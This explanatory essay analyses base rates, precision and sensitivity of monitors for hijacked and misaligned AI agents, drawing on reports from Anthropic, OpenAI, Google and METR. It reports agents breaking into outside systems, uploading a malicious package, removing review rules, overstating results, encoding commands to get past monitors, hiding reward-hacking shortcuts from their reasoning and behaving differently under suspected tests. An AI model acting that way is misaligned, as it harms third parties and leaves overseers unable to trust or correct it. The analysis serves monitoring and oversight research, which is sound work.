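*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search that Anthropic ran in 2026, after Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents already known, and no others as severe.

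The first stage flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for each incident. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read them all, so the search was practical only because a model did the second reading.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Much of the research on such detectors concerns hijacked agents. An agent is hijacked when someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Deepfake test sets have the same problem, since they tend to consist mostly of fakes.

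The researchers then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic trajectories. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its inputs are the tools an agent called and ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' output. With the threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of the attacks in the test data and flagged 19% of the harmless trajectories.

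In a test where about half of the trajectories were attacks, 80% of the detector's alerts were correct. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the detector would raise about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones per 1,000 sessions, so 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. If they hijacked 0.1% of sessions, that share would fall to 0.4%.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector screens. In the test, 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives, which closely resembled attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary ones. At 2% prevalence, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose agents often do unusual but permitted work could therefore get three times as many false alerts per true alert as a company with more routine tasks.

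Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. After each step, it uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. The table gives its results on AgentDrift and on trajectories from AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs.

| Language model and benchmark | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
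|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

The stronger model helped a lot on one benchmark and made things slightly worse on the other. The 32% is uncertain, with an interval from 20% to 59%, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs. False alerts build up partly because AlignmentCheck flags a whole run if it flags any single step. With a false-positive rate of 3% per step, a run of six steps has a 17% chance of a false alert.

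One detector in the study, which used the words in each trajectory, had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and flagged none of the 825 harmless trajectories. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. The detector had apparently learned how the AgentDrift data was generated.

Error rates measured on hijacked agents may not hold for misaligned ones, though the same arithmetic applies to both. In a hijack, an outsider supplies the goal, and the planted text may be easy to recognise. In AgentDojo, searching for a fixed set of five phrases identified 99.6% of the successful attacks without flagging any harmless run. An agent that exceeds its instructions while trying to finish the user's task leaves no such phrases behind.

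### Monitors in commercial coding agents

The published error rates of commercial monitors are much lower. Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a monitor approves or blocks these actions instead. Its fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flags.

Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of them, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could be from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the monitor had detected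 the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar monitor called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and Auto-review checks only requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

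Those seven denials are 1% of the actions that Auto-review checked, but 0.07% of all actions. A company comparing two products should check that both vendors use the same denominator.

In a separate test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied may not all be false positives, since people sometimes approve dangerous commands. Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour.

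besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a web summary of a stress test with 128 scenarios, reports a less favourable result. The testers judged 253 actions, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of those 142 (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%), so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary work, but they show how far a monitor's performance can fall when it is hard to tell what the user has authorised.

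The last column below assumes that one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Dangerous actions missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |
| Codex Auto-review | up to 0.9% | 9.7% | 9% or more |
| Claude Code in the stress test | 19.8% | 81% | 0.1% |

At this prevalence, about five out of six blocks by even the best of these monitors would be false. For most of its blocks to be correct, at least about one action in 200 would have to be dangerous. The high rate of false blocks may be acceptable when a false block only leads to a retry.

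The number of blocks does not show whether a monitor is useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions contain that many checked actions, false alarms alone could explain the figure.

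OpenAI's code reviewer has an easier task because ordinary bugs are common. In 2025 it commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by Codex, and the authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments. The 46% figure is a rough measure of usefulness rather than precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

### Two per cent of coding sessions

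The base rate of misaligned actions depends heavily on the definition. Researchers who counted every episode in which a developer had to correct or push back against a coding agent found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions. By that definition misalignment is common, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of a few per cent would be good enough for many purposes.

Another group looked for more serious behaviour in 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from its own work. A language model, Claude Opus 5, used detailed written criteria to judge whether the agent in each transcript had weakened a check on its work without permission or overstated what it had achieved. Severe cases of weakening a check appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions, and severe overstatements in 1.8%. In one example, an agent removed the rule that someone else had to review its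 code, merged the code into the main version and then restored the rule.

The researchers took several steps to avoid false positives. They ran the criteria on 100 random transcripts, read cases the judge model had rated severe, and revised the wording of the criteria. They compared the verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the strongest defence of the agent in each severe case, and it could overturn the verdict. Finally, they reviewed disagreements between the two models.

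These checks probably removed many errors, but an estimate this low is very sensitive to those that remain. Even if the judge flagged none of 100 harmless transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is more than the 1.9% that it flagged. The table shows estimates after the Rogan–Gladen correction, assuming that the judge catches 80% of severe cases.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
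|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 48% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

Reading every flagged transcript would show more directly how many alerts are real. There are at most about 160 severe cases of each kind, so one person could do this in a few weeks. It would not find cases that were never flagged. The researchers found lies of omission hard to detect because a judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that an agent left something out.

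The 1.9% may also not apply to other users. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one person, possibly because that person's instructions contained many explicit review rules. Agents can only evade reviews that someone requires, so a careful team that requires many reviews may record more violations than a team that requires few.

Anthropic reports a much lower figure in a document on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, where certain misaligned actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a session can contain many, so this rate is not directly comparable with 1.9% of sessions. It also excludes any actions the monitoring missed. If the prevalence were 0.01%, and a monitor had 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, less than 1% of the completions it flagged would contain one of these actions.

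### A better-behaved model makes alerts less reliable

A company can change the prevalence of misbehavior overnight by replacing one model with another. Anthropic measures part of this change with a test called Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help them finish. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that, after reaching outside, recent Claude models misbehaved far less often than earlier ones. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

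Suppose an older model uses outside credentials or files in 39% of runs and its successor does so in 3.1%. In 1,000 runs of each model, a monitor that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would produce the following alerts.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model uses outside credentials or files | 390 | 31 |
| True alerts | 312 | 25 |
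| False alerts | 6 | 10 |
| Precision | 98% | 72% |

A reviewer could safely assume that an alert was real with the older model, but more than a quarter of alerts would be false with the newer one, although the monitor had not changed. The total falls from 318 alerts to about 35, so reviewers would have much less to do, but a manager who judged the monitor by its precision alone might think it had broken.

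The share of alerts that are real depends as much on the definition of a violation as on the choice of model. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that newer Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found in 0.6–1.6%. The same monitor would have a precision of about 96–97% for detecting any reach outside the sandbox and 33–57% for detecting misuse.

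Even that is optimistic if the monitor is more likely to flag harmless reaches outside the sandbox than other harmless runs. Suppose a model reaches outside in 250 of 1,000 runs and misuses what it finds in ten of them. If the monitor catches eight of the ten misuses, but also flags 10% of the harmless reaches and 1% of the runs that stay inside, it raises about 32 false alerts, and its precision is 20%.

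Siren's rates come from scenarios designed to elicit violations, so they don't estimate how common violations are in ordinary use, where most agents have a secure sandbox or no reason to leave it. The monitor's error rates could also change with the model. If the newer model's remaining violations are subtler, the monitor will catch fewer than 80% of them.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It caught agents encoding commands to get past other monitors, calling copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet.

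If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor wrongly raised a moderate alert for at most one conversation in 20,000, a false-positive rate of 0.005%, even if all 1,000 alerts were false. The 0.1% rate in the example of ten million trajectories is 20 times higher and would have produced 20,000 false alerts here. OpenAI's reviewers received about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough to read easily.

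The precision of those alerts is harder to work out. Many came from deliberate tests in which OpenAI's staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. A flag on such a test is correct, but it doesn't show an agent misbehaving in ordinary work. If 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests, for instance, at most 400 could be real incidents.

Severity tiers work like several thresholds on the same monitor. OpenAI reserves the highest tier for rare and more serious misalignment, such as coherent scheming, and no real conversation reached it. People review the more severe cases within 30 minutes, and the moderate alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. Tiers let a company record minor or doubtful cases without having someone read each one immediately. They help only if the monitor rates severity accurately, because a serious case with a low rating may go unread for a long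 time.

A low number of alerts is good evidence that there were few false alarms, but it is little help in estimating how many cases the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is mildly reassuring, although employees are most likely to notice conspicuous cases, which would also be easy for a monitor to detect.

### When reviewers stop looking

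Axelsson predicted that people would lose faith in alarms that were often false, but had no experiment in computer security to support this. Anthropic has since run an experiment on a related problem, the approval prompts in coding agents. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

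Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command they were shown. The rejection rate was about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its rate did not depend on session length. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

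In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If testers reject harmless prompts at the same rate, they are nearly 6 times as likely to reject a dangerous prompt as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. By then, an observer could infer very little from a rejection about whether the command was dangerous.

The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them more careless than a programmer with a real database to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode beats manual approval. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since all the testers had equally little at stake. It fits the low-prevalence effect that Josephs and colleagues found with deepfakes.

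Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker because it covers only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. If the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, their share of serious cases will be lower even if auto mode is no safer. Comparing the number of serious cases per 1,000 sessions in each mode, flagged or not, would avoid this problem.

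Users also avoid prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users have set rules that allow practically any command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. Prompts that are nearly always unnecessary therefore lead people to turn off the protection they need for the rare command that matters.

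People can still pay attention when a decision seems worth making. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests a company should send people fewer alerts, with more context in each. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, Auto-review reduced interruptions from 720 to three per 10,000 actions. Reviewers who see so few alerts may still approve them out of habit. A company can check for this by occasionally planting a dangerous action among the alerts and counting how often reviewers catch it.

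## What the absence of alarms shows

If a monitor raises no alert about a trajectory, the trajectory is almost certainly harmless. This is true even of a very poor monitor, because nearly all trajectories are harmless to begin with. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that really are genuine or harmless. Of N items, (1 − π)N are harmless, and the monitor leaves a share 1 − FPR of those unflagged. It also fails to flag a share 1 − TPR of the πN targets, so

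negative predictive value = ((1 − π) × (1 − FPR)) / ((1 − π) × (1 − FPR) + π × (1 − TPR))

The table compares a program that never flags anything with a monitor that has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Prevalence | Never flags anything | 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 99.99998% |

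When 20 log entries in a million are intrusive, the negative predictive value is close to 1 whatever the detection rate. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse" and saw no cause for concern.

If a system catches no intrusions, a log entry without an alarm has a 1 in 50,000 chance of belonging to one. If the system catches 70% of intrusive entries, the chance is about 1 in 167,000. Both chances are negligible for a single entry, but over a whole day the first system misses 20 intrusive entries and the second misses six, which matters to whoever is responsible for the site.

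### Ten million trajectories without an alarm

A company usually wants to know how often its agents misbehave, and a long period without alarms can help to answer that if the monitor works. Let s be the monitor's sensitivity. Each trajectory raises a true alert with probability π × s, so the chance that n independent trajectories raise no alert is at most

(1 − π × s)ⁿ

By the rule of three, this falls to 5% when π × s is about 3/n. After n trajectories without an alarm, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the misalignment rate is below about

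3 / (n × s)

False alarms would only make an absence of alerts less likely, so leaving them out of the calculation is cautious. The table applies the formula to 10 million trajectories. The last column gives the chance of no true alert if exactly ten of them are misaligned.

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the rate | Misaligned trajectories at that rate | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
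| 80% | 1 in 2.7 million | about 4 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 330,000 | 30 | 35% |
| 0% | no limit | any number | 100% |

The third column is 3/s, which does not depend on n. If the company screened 100 million trajectories without an alarm, the limit on the rate would be one tenth as high, but the same number of misaligned trajectories could have gone undetected.

A company rarely knows its monitor's sensitivity to a behaviour it has never seen. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the monitor catches 80% of cases and a 10% chance that it catches none. It also thinks there is a 50% chance that ten of the 10 million trajectories contain the behaviour and a 50% chance that none do. If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability that the behaviour is present falls from 50% to 9%, while the probability that the monitor cannot detect it rises from 10% to 18%. Screening more trajectories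 hardly changes either figure, because a monitor that cannot detect the behaviour would raise no true alarm however many trajectories were screened. The company has to test the monitor to get the probability that the behaviour is present well below 9%.

### OpenAI's highest severity tier

No real conversation reached the highest severity tier of OpenAI's monitor, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the monitor read 20 million trajectories, the upper limit on the rate of such behaviour is about 1 in 5 million at a sensitivity of 80%, and 1 in 670,000 at 10%.

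Sensitivity here is the chance that the monitor detects a serious case and rates it as serious. A case of scheming that it rated as moderate would leave the highest tier empty, as would a case it missed. The moderate alerts show that the monitor was running and could detect agents working around restrictions, but they are weak evidence that it would recognise scheming.

The formula also assumes that the trajectories are independent, which is doubtful because copies of a model tend to act alike in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In a different exercise, Anthropic found four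 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. A behaviour can evidently be very rare in ordinary work but common in one unusual situation.

Suppose OpenAI's 20 million trajectories came from 10,000 kinds of task, and the agents misbehaved either in every trajectory of a given kind or in none. The data would contain only 10,000 independent observations. Even with a perfect monitor, the upper limit would be 1 in 3,300 kinds of task, and that limit would not apply to kinds of task that had not yet come up.

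### Why sensitivity is hard to measure

A company needs a collection of misaligned trajectories to measure sensitivity directly, and it cannot get one by reading unflagged trajectories at random. If reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, up to 0.1% of unflagged trajectories could still be misaligned. In a pool of 10 million, that is up to 10,000 cases.

A second monitor can help estimate the original monitor's sensitivity if there are real cases to find. If it finds 25 and the original monitor flagged ten of those, the estimated sensitivity is about 40%. The true figure is probably lower, because some cases are likely to be hard for both monitors. If neither monitor finds anything, this method gives no estimate.

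Developers also test monitors on staged examples, in which someone writes a misaligned trajectory or instructs a model to misbehave. These may be easier to detect than real cases, because the person who staged them had a clear idea of what counts as misbehaviour. They could also be harder to detect if the testers tried to make them subtle. If a monitor catches 80% of staged cases but only 10% of real ones, the true upper limit on the misalignment rate is eight times what the developer calculates from the staged cases.

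The alternative is to put a model in a tempting situation and see what it does, but the model may suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this and still behave as it otherwise would.

Anthropic has some evidence that suspecting a test affects what its models do. It had an investigator examine audit transcripts with tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size of this effect,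 or of whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests underestimate how often they misbehave. Testers also get an unrepresentative set of cases of misbehavior for checking their monitors, because the cases come only from runs where the model didn't suspect a test or misbehaved anyway.

This problem already affects comparisons between models. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in their studies of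 the AISI incident. The models may have behaved better because of improved training, which should also help in ordinary work, or because they recognised the test, in which case they might behave no better outside it.

Any measurement of sensitivity may also go out of date quickly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a company's alerts become rarer as these properties weaken, its agents may be behaving better or its monitor may be missing more misbehavior.

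### Google's training error

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which signs of reward hacking became rarer while the behaviour itself apparently became more common. Reward hacking is taking shortcuts that earn the model a high score without doing the task as intended. A penalty for these shortcuts, meant for the model's answers, also applied by mistake to its written reasoning.

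Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who counted only the terms might have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. Counting the shortcuts it openly admitted would also have been misleading. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, matching the 26% increase.

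| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Estimate if sensitivity stays at 88.8% | 1,000 | 902 |

A monitor that relied only on these mentions would have a sensitivity of 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. A company that corrected for the original sensitivity would estimate that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, when they had risen by 26% and the number the monitor missed had quadrupled.

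The run was small and not part of any production model, and the 26% comes from features that only suggest a shortcut. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the error as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This precaution may not always be enough. In small experiments by lukemarks, penalising a model for admitting, in its final output, to a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. This apparently did not happen in Google's comparison run, so the effect may depend on how developers train the model. A monitor that also examines the agent's actions would depend less on what the model discloses.

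### How Anthropic found four incidents

Anthropic's search for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests is an unusually well-documented attempt to find rare events in old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet.

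That search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth incident from January among them. The original search missed this incident because it never covered the transcript, not because it misjudged it. Gaps in coverage lower a monitor's overall sensitivity just as errors of judgement do. If a monitor catches 80% of cases in the records it checks but checks only half of the records, it catches 40% overall.

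Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. At that sensitivity, the search would have had a 28% chance of missing both of two further incidents. Known incidents may also be easier to find, since investigators already know what to look for.

The larger search is still good evidence that such break-ins were very rare in those records. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of misalignment, because its first stage kept only transcripts with signs of internet access.

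Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity filters of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards also caught two. Catching two of three incidents is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%.

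These new monitors missed only the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor's average sensitivity can therefore be a poor guide to its sensitivity to the worst cases.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a task that couldn't be solved within its scope with mixed signals about whether the cybersecurity exercise was real. Anthropic has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

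### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report distinguishes between pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, but claims only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. This difference makes sense statistically, because pervasive misalignment would affect many trajectories and even a weak monitor would probably catch some of them, while a behaviour that depends on unusual circumstances might never appear in the records. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

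Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

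The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers did not check the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that it made no redactions and that its conclusions did not change.

If a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether a monitor would notice one, so an argument from limited capabilities does not require an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity. But this argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and companies will then need better evidence about what their monitors miss.

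### How agents differ from students

A missed AI-written essay gives a student an undeserved mark, but a missed misaligned trajectory could involve a deleted database or a break-in at another company. Suppose reviewing an alert costs $20 and catching a misaligned trajectory in time prevents $1 million of harm. An alert is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being real.

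If one trajectory in a million is misaligned, an alert needs a likelihood ratio of only 20 to reach the break-even probability of about 1 in 50,000. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 4% false-positive rate would just meet this requirement. Among 10 million trajectories, it would raise about 400,000 alerts, and reviewing them would cost $8 million and prevent $8 million of harm. A university that had to be 91% sure before accusing a student would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million at the same prevalence.

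Because a miss is so harmful, there is a good case for a much lower threshold for reviewing an agent's work than for accusing a student, and for a lower threshold for blocking actions that nobody can undo. The case for blocking other actions is weaker, because frequent interruptions lead people to switch the protection off.

A company can also re-read an agent's record and rerun its task. In July, Anthropic said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It changed its mind after studying the transcripts more closely and rerunning the models from chosen points with edited evidence. One model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so an agent that behaves well once may have done so by chance. A university can't run a comparable test, because a student rewriting an essay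 would remember the first attempt.

Rereading and rerunning make false alerts easier to resolve, which favours a lower threshold for review. But a rerun in which the agent behaves well does not prove that an alert was false. If a model misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, ten reruns would all be harmless about 10% of the time, and if it misbehaved in 1% of runs, about 90% of the time. The model might also behave well because it recognises the rerun as a test.

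Copies of an AI model are the same program, so if one misbehaves, the others could do the same in similar circumstances, whereas one student's cheating is little evidence about any other student. The company can prevent harm across all the copies by fixing the problem. Finding the first confirmed case is therefore much more valuable than preventing the harm in that one trajectory, which is another reason to set a lower threshold.

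However, if the behaviour recurs, the company can learn about it even if the monitor misses most cases. A monitor with 20% sensitivity has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten independent cases. A company that only wants to know whether its model does something can therefore use a stricter threshold than one that must stop every instance. This does not help with a behaviour that might occur only once and do great damage.

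Because a finding applies to every copy of a model, a mistaken one can affect all its users. A company might withdraw the model because someone misread a transcript. It should therefore require much stronger evidence to withdraw a model than to have someone read a flagged trajectory.
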